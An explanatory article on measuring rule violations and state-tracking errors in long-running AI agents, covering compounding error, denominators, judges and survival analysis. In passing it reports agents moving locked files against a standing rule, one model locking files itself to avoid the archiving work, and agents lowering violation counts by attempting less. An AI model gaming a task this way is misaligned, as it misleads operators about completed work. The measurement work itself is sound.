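# Measuring how AI agents lose track of state and rules over long tasks

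## What an agent has to keep track of during a long task

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a file system or a web browser, by issuing commands or calling tools. It receives the result of each action before it chooses the next. A step is one action and the observation that follows it. An episode is one continuous run, from the agent's first instruction until it finishes or someone resets it. Some studies count turns instead. A turn is one exchange with a user or the environment, and it may include several steps. At every step the model works from its context, which is the text it can read at that moment. The context contains the model's instructions and as much of the record of earlier commands and results as fits into its context window. Software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, carries out the commands and controls what goes into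 the context.

Agents now work on longer tasks with less human supervision. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, describes agents that run indefinitely without direct supervision, sleeping between stretches of work and carrying stored information from one to the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an agent can complete with a stated probability. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), reporting on METR's November 2026 update, put the tasks that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish at about one human working week. This figure measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the agent runs, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically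 several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Still, an agent that misreads its situation in the middle of an overnight job may build on the mistake for hours before anyone checks.

### An agent that archives files

Take a task modelled on an experiment by Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*. An agent has to move every unlocked log file into an archive and must never touch a locked file. Meanwhile a background process locks and unlocks files. Each time it does so, a message names the file whose lock has changed but leaves out the new value. An episode might begin like this, with the true state of the two remaining files in the right-hand columns, which the agent does not see:

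| Step | Command | What the agent sees | beta.log | gamma.log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | alpha.log unlocked, beta.log locked, gamma.log unlocked | locked | unlocked |
| 1 | move alpha.log to the archive | "ok" | locked | unlocked |
| 2 | list the folder | beta.log, gamma.log; the lock of gamma.log has changed | locked | locked |
| 3 | list the archive | alpha.log; the lock of beta.log has changed | unlocked | locked |

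At step 4 the agent should move beta.log and leave gamma.log alone, the reverse of what the opening list suggests.

The state is the set of facts about the environment that determine which actions are currently correct or permitted. Here it consists of where each file is and whether it is locked. State tracking means working out the current state from the history of events and actions. For the locks, the agent only has to count changes, because a lock has its initial value after an even number of changes and the opposite value after an odd number. The ban on touching locked files is a standing rule, an instruction that applies for the whole episode even as the state changes. The agent needs both the rule and the current state to choose a permitted command.

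Suppose the agent moves gamma.log at step 4. This is a violation, but we cannot tell from the command alone what went wrong. The agent may have relied on the opening list and overlooked the message at step 2. In that case, it had a wrong belief about the state, where "belief" is shorthand for whatever the agent assumes in its reasoning or commands.

The agent may instead have tracked the lock correctly but lost the standing rule. This can happen in a long episode when the record outgrows the context window and the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a procedure known as compaction. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out that a summary focused on the current task can easily omit a rule that doesn't come up until the agent breaks it.

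An agent can also have the correct lock value and the rule in front of it and still issue the forbidden command, at least if it runs on a small model. With reasoning switched off, the Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B models that Mouseli and Moayedi tested still moved files that an accurate table, placed just before the command, listed as locked. This failure needs a different repair from the others. Displaying the locks more clearly may correct a wrong belief, and repeating the ban may restore a lost rule, but neither helps much when the agent already has the correct value and the rule. In that case, it is safer to have the file system refuse the command.

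An agent can also be wrong about the state without breaking the rule. If it still treats beta.log as locked at step 4, it will leave the file where it is, which breaks no rule but fails the task. An agent that misses two changes to the same lock ends up with the right value by luck.

### Displayed, derivable and hidden state

How much the agent has to track depends on what the environment shows it. If every observation ended with an up-to-date list of locks, the agent could forget everything that had happened since the start and still move the right file. Any mistake would then come from misreading the list or acting on it incorrectly.

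The locks in the example are derivable. The history determines them completely, but no single line states them, so the agent has to combine the opening list with the later messages. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler task of the same type. The context includes a dictionary that assigns numbers to many common words. Each turn lists one or more of these words, and the model has to keep a running total of their numbers. The model has all the information it needs, but the only totals it can look back at are its own earlier answers, which may be wrong.

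If the background process worked silently, the locks would be hidden. The agent could not infer them from the history and would have to check, for instance with the command "stat", which reports the lock of a single file. The result would be reliable only until the next silent change. With hidden state, the agent needs to recognize that its information may be out of date and check before it acts. An agent that moves files without checking may avoid errors many times by luck, so an error-free record is weaker evidence of careful tracking here than it would be with displayed locks.

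A fact can move from one category to another within an episode. If compaction drops the message at step 2, the lock on gamma.log is no longer derivable from what the agent can read, and the agent can recover it only by checking again. Mouseli and Moayedi avoided this complication by keeping the full history in context throughout. A simple program that replayed the history recovered every lock exactly, so missing information cannot explain the errors they observed.

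A larger context window therefore solves only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues criticize the literature for conflating the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and whether a system retains information across steps or sessions. These vary independently. An agent with a small window could archive files for a thousand steps if each observation displayed the locks and the harness kept repeating the rule. An agent that can read its entire history may still miscount the changes to gamma.log.

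### Accumulating errors and declining accuracy

Suppose the archive holds hundreds of files and the job takes hundreds of steps. Agents usually do worse on longer jobs, for two possible reasons. Errors may accumulate because every step carries some risk and a longer job has more steps, even if the agent itself doesn't change. Or the agent may degrade, meaning that the risk at a given kind of step rises as the episode goes on.

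The arithmetic of pure accumulation is short. Let p be the step accuracy, the share of single steps that the agent does correctly. If p is the same at every step, if the steps are independent, and if any single error ruins the task, then the probability of success over H steps is p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. To find the length at which the agent succeeds with probability s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

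H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99, success over 100 steps is 0.99^100, about 37%. The length at which the agent succeeds half the time is ln(0.5) / ln(0.99), or −0.693 divided by −0.01005, which comes to about 69 steps. Higher accuracies give much longer runs:

| Step accuracy p | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | 50% length | 90% length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
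| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 693 steps | 105 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the manageable task about ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues drew the optimistic conclusion that raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% extends the task an agent can manage from 69 steps to 693, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. They also stressed that the assumptions are simplifications. Real agents sometimes notice an error and undo it, which lifts their success rate above p^H. An agent that has moved the wrong file can often move it back, but it cannot do the same for a deleted file, and moving a locked file back does not undo the violation.

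If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p = 0.99, it succeeds on 90% of ten-step tasks, 61% of fifty-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and 13% of two-hundred-step tasks. After 190 steps without an error, it has the same 90% chance of completing the next ten as it had of completing the first ten. A falling success curve therefore doesn't prove that an agent gets worse during a task.

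The literature does not always distinguish a decline in step accuracy from the compounding of errors at a constant step accuracy. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for locating failures in long tasks, uses "degradation" for the way a small error rate per step compounds. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and found that a geometric curve, as in p^H, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal also calls this degradation, although a constant step accuracy produces the same curve. Mittal also reports that average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long episodes to 0.44 in the last third. This is the right kind of evidence for a decline, but Mittal writes that errors "behave as absorbing states", so some of the late errors may be early ones carried forward.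 The paper's projections need even more caution, because they start from an average step accuracy of 0.61 and give 42% over eight steps, whereas the formula gives 2%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant hazard fitted METR's early data on software tasks reasonably well. The hazard is the probability that an agent fails at a given point if it hasn't failed before then, and Ord measured it per minute of human working time. If the hazard is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Ord gave up the hypothesis in February 2026. He wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that new fits by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that the hazard falls as a task proceeds, as if agents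 became more reliable along the way.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the curve cannot support that conclusion either, because its points come from different tasks, and tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant accuracy of 0.99 per step on half of all tasks and 0.90 on the other half. Its average risk of failure per step starts at 5.5%. After twenty steps, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so the surviving attempts are mainly at easy ones and the average risk is about 2.2%, though the agent has not become more reliable on either kind of task. Zhao also proved that curves of the kind METR and Hamilton fitted can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task, no matter how precisely the curves are measured.

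Comparing an agent with the p^H baseline tells us a little more. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) made this comparison for Qwen3 30B, which solved 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the baseline predicts 0.758^4, or 33.0%, but the model solved 22.2%. The shortfall could mean that the agent degrades during long tasks or that the longer tasks contain harder steps. Difficulty does seem to have varied, because average success across the ten models in the study was slightly higher on the very long tasks (52.1%) than on the long ones (50.5%). Apart from chance, this could not happen if the very long tasks were simply longer versions of the long ones. Chen and colleagues call independent compounding "a useful null model", which seems right, since it gives a number to compare results with but doesn't explain why they depart from it.

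A fall in step accuracy is evidence of degradation if the steps stay equally hard. In the archive, an investigator could pick out files whose lock has changed exactly once since the agent last saw its value, and compare how often the agent treats them correctly around step 10 and around step 500. Without that restriction, the comparison would be misleading, because a lock that has changed thirty times is harder to track at any point in the episode. The scoring also has to disregard earlier mistakes. Under Sinha and colleagues' definition of step accuracy, a step is correct if it makes the right change to the previous state, even if that state was wrong. Otherwise one slip in a running total would make every later step count as wrong, and accumulation would be mistaken for degradation. Scored this way at each turn, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in their 2025 experiments became less accurate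 as the task went on.

This difference determines whether restarting the agent partway through a job helps. Splitting a hundred-step job into ten fresh episodes of ten steps doesn't help an agent with a constant step accuracy of 0.99. Each episode has a 90.4% chance of success, so the chance that all ten succeed is 37%, the same as in one continuous run. If the agent's accuracy degrades over the task, fresh starts keep it in its more accurate early phase and raise the success rate, provided that each new episode begins with the standing rule and the current locks.

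## How to count rule violations and state errors

To tell whether an agent breaks the lock rule more often at step 500 than at step 10, an investigator needs more than a log of commands. The investigator must also know what the rule forbade at each moment, which files were locked, and how many chances the agent had to break the rule.

### From the log to a rate

The rule has to be exact enough for a program to apply. "Never touch a locked file" doesn't specify whether checking a file's status counts as touching it, or whether a command that the file system blocks counts as a violation. Mouseli and Moayedi counted only commands to move or delete a file that was still in the log folder, because these would have worked if the file were unlocked. They call these commands eligible attempts, and count one as a violation if the file was locked. Their file system blocked the violations, so the count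 measures what the agent tried to do rather than any damage.

Next, the investigator establishes the true state by replaying the history. A simulator starts from the same initial state, runs the recorded commands in order and records the state just before each one. Background events must recur exactly, and they do if the simulator draws them from a random number generator with the same starting value, or seed. Mouseli and Moayedi's replay worked this way. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a test of inexpensive models on a new strategy game, reports a replay of 800 games with no mismatches. A mismatch would mean that the log is incomplete or that the simulator follows different rules from the environment. An investigator usually can't replay a live system, such as a company's mail server, and has to record its state while the agent runs.

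With the state in hand, the investigator marks every opportunity, meaning every moment at which the agent could break the rule. Listing a folder can't break the lock rule, so a listing is a step but not an opportunity. The violation rate is

V = violations / opportunities

In the file-lock study, the opportunities are the eligible attempts.

The last step is to plot V against position in the episode, preferably with a separate curve for each kind of violation. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) has such a plot for OthelloGPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. It shows the probability at each move number, averaged over 1,000 games, that the network chooses an occupied square, an empty square that captures nothing, or a square that would be legal only for the other player. The probability of an illegal move stays below about 7% but rises with the move number. The rise alone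 doesn't show that the network loses track of the board, because late positions differ from early ones. Curves from agent studies are also harder to interpret because their late parts include only the episodes that lasted that long.

### Choosing the denominator

Suppose an episode in the archive lasts 40 steps. The agent tries to move a file at steps 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 19, 24, 29, 33 and 38, and spends the other thirty steps on listings and status checks. The files at steps 33 and 38 are locked. That makes ten opportunities and two violations:

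| Denominator | Whole episode | Steps 1–20 | Steps 21–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2/40 = 5% | 0/20 = 0% | 2/20 = 10% |
| Opportunities | 2/10 = 20% | 0/6 = 0% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Episodes with any violation | 1/1 = 100% | 0/1 = 0% | 1/1 = 100% |

The rate per step is the chance of catching a violation at a randomly chosen moment. The rate per opportunity is the relevant one for tracking because it covers only the moments when the lock matters. An operator can use the share of episodes with a violation to estimate how many jobs will include one, but this share rises in longer jobs simply because they contain more opportunities. At a constant 20% per opportunity, it reaches 89% after ten independent opportunities.

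The jump from 0% to 50% comes from only two violations, so it is weak evidence of degradation. If the agent were equally likely to err at any of the ten attempts, both violations would fall among the last four in 6 of the 45 possible arrangements, or 13% of the time.

A second agent also runs for 40 steps but attempts only five moves, one of them on a locked file. Its violation rate per step is 2.5%, half the first agent's, but its rate per attempt is the same 20%. The per-step rate is lower only because the second agent attempts fewer moves. Counting per attempt doesn't entirely prevent an agent from scoring better by doing less. If the first agent had stopped moving files after step 30, it would have finished with eight attempts and no violations.

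For this reason, Mouseli and Moayedi also tried a denominator that depends less on what the agent chooses to attempt. It counts every file in the log folder at every turn as an opportunity. An idle agent still scores zero on locked files, so they compared the share of locked files that the agent moved with the share of unlocked files that it moved. A careful agent moves a small share of the locked files and a large share of the unlocked ones, while an idle agent moves a small share of both. The agent's earlier commands still determine which files remain in the folder, so this denominator isn't fully independent of its behaviour.

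The choice of denominator can reverse a finding. In Mouseli and Moayedi's test, giving Qwen3-8B an accurate table of the locks cut its violation rate per attempt from 49% (21 of 43) to 32% (32 of 101). But the number of violations over the same 400 prompts rose from 21 to 32, because the model moved files more often.

A violation rate should therefore be reported with a measure of completed work. In the strategy game in *Legal Is Not Good*, some agents could choose only from a list of legal moves. They made no invalid moves, but they lost every game to a simple rule-based player and most games to a player that moved at random. Two of them took 0.9 and 0.4 actions per turn, compared with 2.8 for the random player, and ended their turns with units idle and money unspent. A success rate can also overstate completed work. In the file-lock study, Qwen3-8B without reasoning sometimes locked log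 files itself, which no rule forbade but which meant it didn't have to archive them. Counting those episodes as failures lowered its success rate from 44% to 34%.

### Invalid commands and broken rules

Many benchmarks report a rate of invalid or illegal actions, which can look like a violation rate but often measures something else. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GameWorld*, a benchmark of 34 browser games published in April, define the Invalid Action Rate as

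IAR = 1 − (valid actions / proposed actions)

with both counts summed over all runs. An action is invalid if the software can't find a usable command in the model's reply, or if the command lies outside the controls that the game permits. A reply that breaks off in the middle of a command because the model reasoned for too long is invalid, and so is a mouse click in a keyboard-only game. Only the click breaks a rule.

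Ouyang and colleagues report replies without a usable command separately from forbidden or malformed commands. GLM-4.6V had the highest combined rate, 8.3%, but 7.6 points of that were replies without a usable command and only 0.7 points were forbidden or malformed commands. Treating 8.3% as the rate of rule-breaking would overstate it about twelvefold. A stricter output format or a larger allowance for reasoning may fix the missing commands but won't help an agent that has lost track of a rule.

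A low Invalid Action Rate is also weak evidence of state tracking. Under this kind of check, "move gamma.log" is a valid command whether or not gamma.log is locked. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash all had rates of 0.0% but completed only about a fifth of the tasks. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that weaker models forget the available controls in long contexts. They may be right, but one average per agent can't show whether invalid actions become more common as a run goes on.

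If formatting failures and rule violations are counted together, a change in one can hide a change in the other. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), 62.1% of the mistakes per move were failures to produce a usable action and 37.9% were illegal moves. *MINDGAMES* (2026), an arena for strategic and social games, found that in one game formatting errors rose from 62.2% to 89.6% of failures between two stages, and inferred that the later models followed the rules better. The shares alone don't establish this, because the share of rule violations would also fall if formatting errors became more frequent and the number of rule violations stayed the same.

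A well-formed command can be illegal even when the model knows the rules. *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game in which players see only part of the map, logged a reason for each of the 295 illegal actions among 5,258. In 101 cases the model targeted a cell outside its field of view, and in 55 it named a unit that didn't exist or that it didn't own. *Age of LLM* attributes these two groups, about 53% of the illegal actions, to hidden information and poor state tracking rather than to misunderstood rules. That explanation is reasonable for references to units that no longer exist. But a model that targets an unseen cell may instead have forgotten that it needs to see the cell, and the rejection log doesn't show which happened.

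### Measuring belief apart from action

To find out whether the agent had the state wrong, the investigator can copy the run up to the step of interest, ask the agent about the state in the copy, record the answer and discard the copy. Asking in the original run would alter it, because the question prompts the agent to work out the state of the lock and leaves the answer in its context for later steps.

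Mouseli and Moayedi appended a question such as "Is f currently locked?" to saved histories and compared the model's probabilities for "locked" and "unlocked" as the next word, which gives a graded score. The wording of the question can bias this score. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, correct for this by asking the same question without the history and subtracting that score. Suppose the score for "yes" minus "no" is 1.5 with the history and 2.0 without it. The corrected score is −0.5, so the history has pushed the model towards "no" even though it would still answer "yes". If the true answer is "yes", this negative score counts as a wrong belief.

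To check the method, Wang, Leong and colleagues compared the agent's answers to the probe with the reasoning it wrote next, in 100 cases from household tasks. The answers agreed with the reasoning 96% of the time when the reasoning implied "no" and 92% of the time when it implied "yes". This supports using the probe to predict what the agent will write next. It doesn't show that the agent's command depends on the same information, and an agent that answers correctly may not have worked out the answer without being asked.

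In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave models a frozen state and separately asked them factual questions about it and which action to take next. They sorted the states into four groups by whether the model got the facts right and whether it chose the right action. They tested seventeen fast systems, which choose from a list of actions without writing out reasoning, and GPT-6.1, which does reason. For the six most accurate systems, including GPT-6.1, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came at states where the system had answered every factual question correctly.

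Some of these may not be failures of decision, because the questions may have left out a fact that the decision needed. In the archive, an investigator who asks only whether beta.log is locked will get the answer "unlocked" both before and after the agent has archived it, though the right action differs. Li and colleagues give a test for this that doesn't involve the model. They check whether any single action is right in all the states that share the same correct answers. If none is, the answers don't determine the action, and a wrong action after correct answers is weak evidence of a failure of decision.

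They also generated states that pass the test by construction, where an ordered list of rules and a few facts determined the correct action. JEV, a commercial fast model, answered nearly all the questions about those facts correctly and always chose the right action when it saw only the facts. It chose correctly only 79% of the time from the full history, so it does sometimes read the facts correctly but fail to act on them. GPT-6.1 chose correctly 93% of the time from the history, but it had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so its remaining errors on these states came mostly from misreading.

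The investigator can have the model write out the whole state instead of asking about one fact at a time. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the moves of a chess game and asked for the resulting board. They scored the board by the moves it allowed. One measure is the chance that a random sequence of legal moves on the model's board is also legal on the true board, and the other is the chance that a random sequence of legal moves on the true board is also legal on the model's. Counting correct squares would miss serious errors, since a board missing a king can be more than 98% correct and still be an invalid chess position.

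The same scoring suits the archive. Suppose it holds 20 files, two of them unlocked. A table that shows all 20 as locked is 90% correct, but it rules out both moves the agent should make. Showing a locked file as unlocked is more dangerous, because it permits a forbidden move. Harang and colleagues note that the result depends heavily on the prompt's wording, and that a model may write out a state incorrectly only because of the format. A correct reconstruction is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one.

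### Exact checkers and model judges

When the environment exposes its state, a program can do the scoring. *GameWorld* reads 233 variables, such as score and position, directly from its games, and the same run always gets the same score. A program that checks only the final state would miss the violation when an agent moves a locked file and then moves it back, but a check before every command would catch it.

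Exact scoring can also count good actions as errors if the answer key omits them. Li and colleagues re-examined cases in which GPT-6.1 had the facts right but chose an action not listed as correct. They computed the consequences of every choice in three text-based simulators and found that 34%, 64% and 96% of these supposed errors were as good as the listed actions. As agents improve, flaws in the answer key can account for a larger share of their measured error rate.

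Rules such as "don't reveal confidential plans" are hard to check with a program, and many systems have no simulator. In these cases, a language model can act as the judge. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), one model infers the database's contents from the record of the run, and a judge compares them with the goal of the task. This avoids the need to build the database, but the inferring model has to do the same kind of state tracking as the agent under test and may make the same mistakes.

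Judges often fail to locate errors in long runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 2,518 human-annotated runs in which the best of six frontier models found the first mistake less than a third of the time. On another collection, the best method identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Deciding whether a given command broke a given rule should be easier, so it makes sense to show the judge a single opportunity to break a rule, with the relevant state, rather than a whole log.

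A judge with high overall accuracy can still give a badly wrong rate when violations are rare. Suppose an agent has 1,000 opportunities to break a rule and does so 20 times. If the judge catches ten of those violations and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 compliant actions, which is 49, it is right about 94% of the time. Yet it reports 59 violations, or 5.9%, when the true rate is 2%. Wang, Wen and colleagues recommend auditing a sample of the judge's verdicts for both false acceptance and false rejection. The sample has to include actions the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because auditing only flagged actions can't reveal the violations it missed.

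### Comparing early and late steps fairly

A matched-depth design places the same decision at several points in a task, so the investigator can compare steps of equal difficulty without searching finished runs for similar decisions. In the archive, a file's lock could change three steps before the agent must decide whether to move the file. The investigator would place this sequence at different depths, with only harmless listings before it. The investigator can instead vary the distance between the event and the decision and keep everything else fixed. Li and colleagues did this with up to 15 irrelevant steps in between, and none of the competent systems lost more than three percentage points.

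Complete matching is difficult. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) compared chains of 4, 8 and 16 operations that began identically, using an agent built on the small model Qwen3-1.7B. When the agent saw only recent results, the average input hardly grew between the shortest and longest chains, from 396 to 430 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), but completed runs fell from 19 of 20 to 4 of 20. With a constant chance of success per operation, 95% over four operations would imply about 81% over sixteen, so compounding alone explains the drop poorly. But the paper notes that the drop isn't purely an effect of length, because file names and outputs still accumulated and the number of permitted calls grew with the chain. Completing a whole chain also differs from getting one matched decision right.

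Paired starting states make comparisons between conditions more precise. Mouseli and Moayedi started each numbered episode from the same state in every condition, so differences between conditions could not come from one having easier files. To test single decisions, they also made pairs of histories that differed only in the initial lock state of one file, which reverses whether the agent may move it. An agent that always moves the file, or never does, gets exactly one of each pair right, so it can't be mistaken for one that tracks the lock. Li and colleagues used a similar method for customer service, editing one field in a record so that company policy called for a different action. Several fast systems answered every factual question about the edited records correctly but changed their action in only 22% to 72% of cases.

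Models usually sample their replies at random, so the same starting state can lead to different runs, and each condition needs several runs. Ouyang and colleagues ran their full benchmark ten times with two Qwen3-VL models under two sets of controls. Success rates were around 13%, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points. A one-point difference between two agents run once each would therefore be weak evidence that one is better.

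The steps within an episode aren't independent evidence either. If the agent misreads a lock at step 12, it may act on the same mistake at steps 15, 19 and 24. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to widen standard errors for observations that come in such clusters. A formula from survey sampling, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, gives a sense of the size of the correction. With n observations per cluster and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of

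1 + ρ(n − 1)

In one example, an agent has ten opportunities to break a rule in each of 50 episodes, and it breaks the rule in 20% of the 500 opportunities. Treating the opportunities as independent gives a margin of about 3.5 percentage points either way. If opportunities in the same episode have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large. The 500 opportunities then carry as much information as 135 independent ones, and the margin widens to about 6.7 points.

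Resampling whole episodes accounts for this without an estimate of ρ. The investigator draws 50 episodes at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, adds up their violations and opportunities, and computes V. After the investigator repeats this several thousand times, the middle 95% of the V values form the interval. Mouseli and Moayedi used 2,000 to 10,000 resamples. To compare conditions, they resampled the shared starting states so that the pairs stayed together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers the same kind of resampling. If several episodes are variants of one task, the task is the unit to resample.

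More steps per episode can't make up for too few episodes. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for standard corrections; with fewer, the intervals tend to be too narrow. Resampling also fails when no episode contains a violation, because every draw then gives a rate of zero, however few episodes there were.

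## Measuring when the first violation comes

Suppose two agents each break the lock rule in half of their episodes. One breaks it within the first ten steps or not at all. The other is reliable for 300 steps and then starts to fail. Restarting every 200 steps would help only the second agent. Since both have the same violation rate per episode, an investigator has to record the step of the first violation to tell them apart, because later violations may only repeat the same mistake.

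The methods for measuring the time to the first violation come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment.

### Survival curves and unfinished observations

A survival curve, S(t), gives the probability that an episode gets through step t without a violation. It is hard to estimate because many episodes end before the agent breaks the rule.

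Suppose an agent runs ten episodes in an archive that is too large to finish, with a limit of 20 steps. In four of them, it first breaks the rule at steps 3, 8, 8 and 15. Another crashes after step 5 and the other five reach the limit, all without a violation. Statisticians call these last six episodes censored, because the investigator knows only that no violation had occurred when observation stopped.

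Counting the crashed episode as a success would put survival at 60%, and counting it as a violation would put it at 50%. The Kaplan–Meier estimator avoids the choice. It uses the crashed episode for the five steps it ran and leaves it out afterwards:

| Step | Episodes still under observation | First violations | Hazard | Survival after this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
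| 8 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 67.5% |
| 15 | 6 | 1 | 16.7% | 56.3% |

The hazard at each step is the number of first violations divided by the number of episodes still under observation. Survival is the product of (1 − hazard) over all steps so far, which equals p^H when the hazard is constant.

More than half of these episodes have no violation, so there is no median time to the first one. The restricted mean survival time is an alternative. It is the area under the survival curve up to a chosen limit, which equals the average step of the first violation if episodes without one count as lasting to the limit. For these episodes, it is 15.0 steps out of 20.

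The estimator assumes that censored episodes would have gone on to fail at the same rate as the rest. A step limit set in advance satisfies this assumption because it doesn't depend on what the agent does. A supervisor who stops runs that look confused violates it, because those runs were probably the most likely to fail, and the survival estimate is then too high. Crashes also need checking. In one public collection of failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that 26 of 58 hand-built runs ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Anyone who scored those runs by their final answers would count the crashes as agent failures.

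### Modelling the hazard

To compare conditions, the investigator can model the hazard directly. The data have one row for each step of each episode, up to the first violation or the end of observation. The row where the violation comes has the value 1, and all the others have 0. A logistic regression on these rows takes the form

ln(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here h is the hazard at step t, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of a violation. Each step has its own baseline α_t, so the risk can rise or fall from step to step. Each x describes a condition, such as 1 if the harness repeats the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and that condition multiplies the odds by e^β. If the baseline hazard is 5%, the odds are 0.053. A condition that doubles the odds to 0.105 raises the hazard to 9.5%.

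In the archive, the investigator would keep only the rows that are opportunities and include the number of lock changes among the x's, so that harder late locks don't raise α_t.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied these methods to 84,540 runs of eight older or small models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The task copies the marshmallow test from psychology. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take one marshmallow and end the run, or wait. If it waited to the end, it got two. The event in the survival curves is taking the marshmallow early, which the instructions allowed at any step. The results therefore show how long a model sticks to a choice, and are not evidence about rule-breaking. They are not evidence about state tracking either, because every observation included the step number.

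About 6% of runs ended at the first step, and the risk was low after that. A model told to play a child had 8.65 times the odds of taking the marshmallow at a given step as a model told to play an adult. But one of the reported figures must be wrong. The restricted mean was 16.47 steps, and about 82% of runs lasted to the end. Even if we count the steps from 0 to 19, the runs that ended early would average fewer than five steps, so their median could not be about 17, as the paper reports.

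### When an episode can end in several ways

Most real jobs end because the agent finishes, and some end because it gives up or asks a person for help. The agent can't break the rule once the job has ended, so these outcomes are competing events for a violation.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, sets out the calculation. Let e_t be the hazard of a violation at attempt t, and h_t the combined hazard of all the ways an episode can end. The probability that an episode has ended in a violation by attempt K is

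F(K) = Σ e_t (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_(t−1)), summed from t = 1 to K

Each term is the chance that the episode is still running just before attempt t, multiplied by the chance that it then ends in a violation. If the hazards are constant, the sum becomes

F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Suppose that at each step an agent has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, a 4% chance of finishing and a 1% chance of giving up. Over 50 steps, the formula gives a 15.9% chance of a violation. If the investigator instead treats finished and abandoned episodes as censored, the Kaplan–Meier method gives 39.5%, which would be the risk if the agent had to keep working for all 50 steps. An operator who wants to know what share of jobs will include a violation needs the 15.9% figure.

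The lower figure is a poor guide to how careful the agent is, though. If the chance of giving up rises to 10% per step and nothing else changes, the probability of a violation drops to 6.7%. The agent is as likely as before to break the rule at any step it reaches, but it reaches fewer steps. Reporting every outcome separately makes this visible, but many evaluations don't do so. In Bouke's audit of 102 agent-safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026, 79 counted running out of budget as a failure.

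Bouke also splits the hazard of a violation into two factors, the chance that the agent attempts a forbidden action and the chance that the environment allows it. In the file-lock study, the second factor was zero because the file system blocked every attempt. Survival analysis would still work there if the first attempt counted as the event.

### How survivors distort the curve

The opening section's example of an agent that only seems to become more reliable, with error rates of 10% and 1% per step, applies to violations too. The table starts with 1,000 episodes at each rate, and each episode ends at its first violation:

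| Step | 10% episodes still running | 1% episodes still running | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 656 | 961 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 387 | 914 | 3.7% |
| 20 | 135 | 826 | 2.3% |
| 40 | 16 | 676 | 1.2% |

At step 20, for example, we expect 13.5 violations from the riskier group and 8.3 from the safer one. That is 21.8 violations among 961 episodes, or 2.3%.

This effect, called survivorship, can even hide a decline in the agents' reliability. Suppose the hazard in every episode grows by 2% of its value at each step, so that every agent is 46% more likely to break the rule at step 20 than at the start. The pooled hazard still falls from 5.5% to 2.8%.

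If the hazard within each episode is constant or falling, the pooled hazard can't rise, apart from chance. A rising pooled hazard is therefore evidence that risk increased within some episodes, whether because the agent got worse or because the steps got harder. A falling pooled hazard is compatible with agents that improve, stay the same or deteriorate. Bogdanov and colleagues' pooled curve spikes early, then falls and stays low, and it combines models and roles with very different hazards. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small also had a second, late peak in risk, which survivorship alone can't explain.

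If episodes continue after a violation, the mix of runs can shift the other way. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations. Late steps then come disproportionately from runs that were already failing, so the violation rate per step can rise even though no run has gotten worse.

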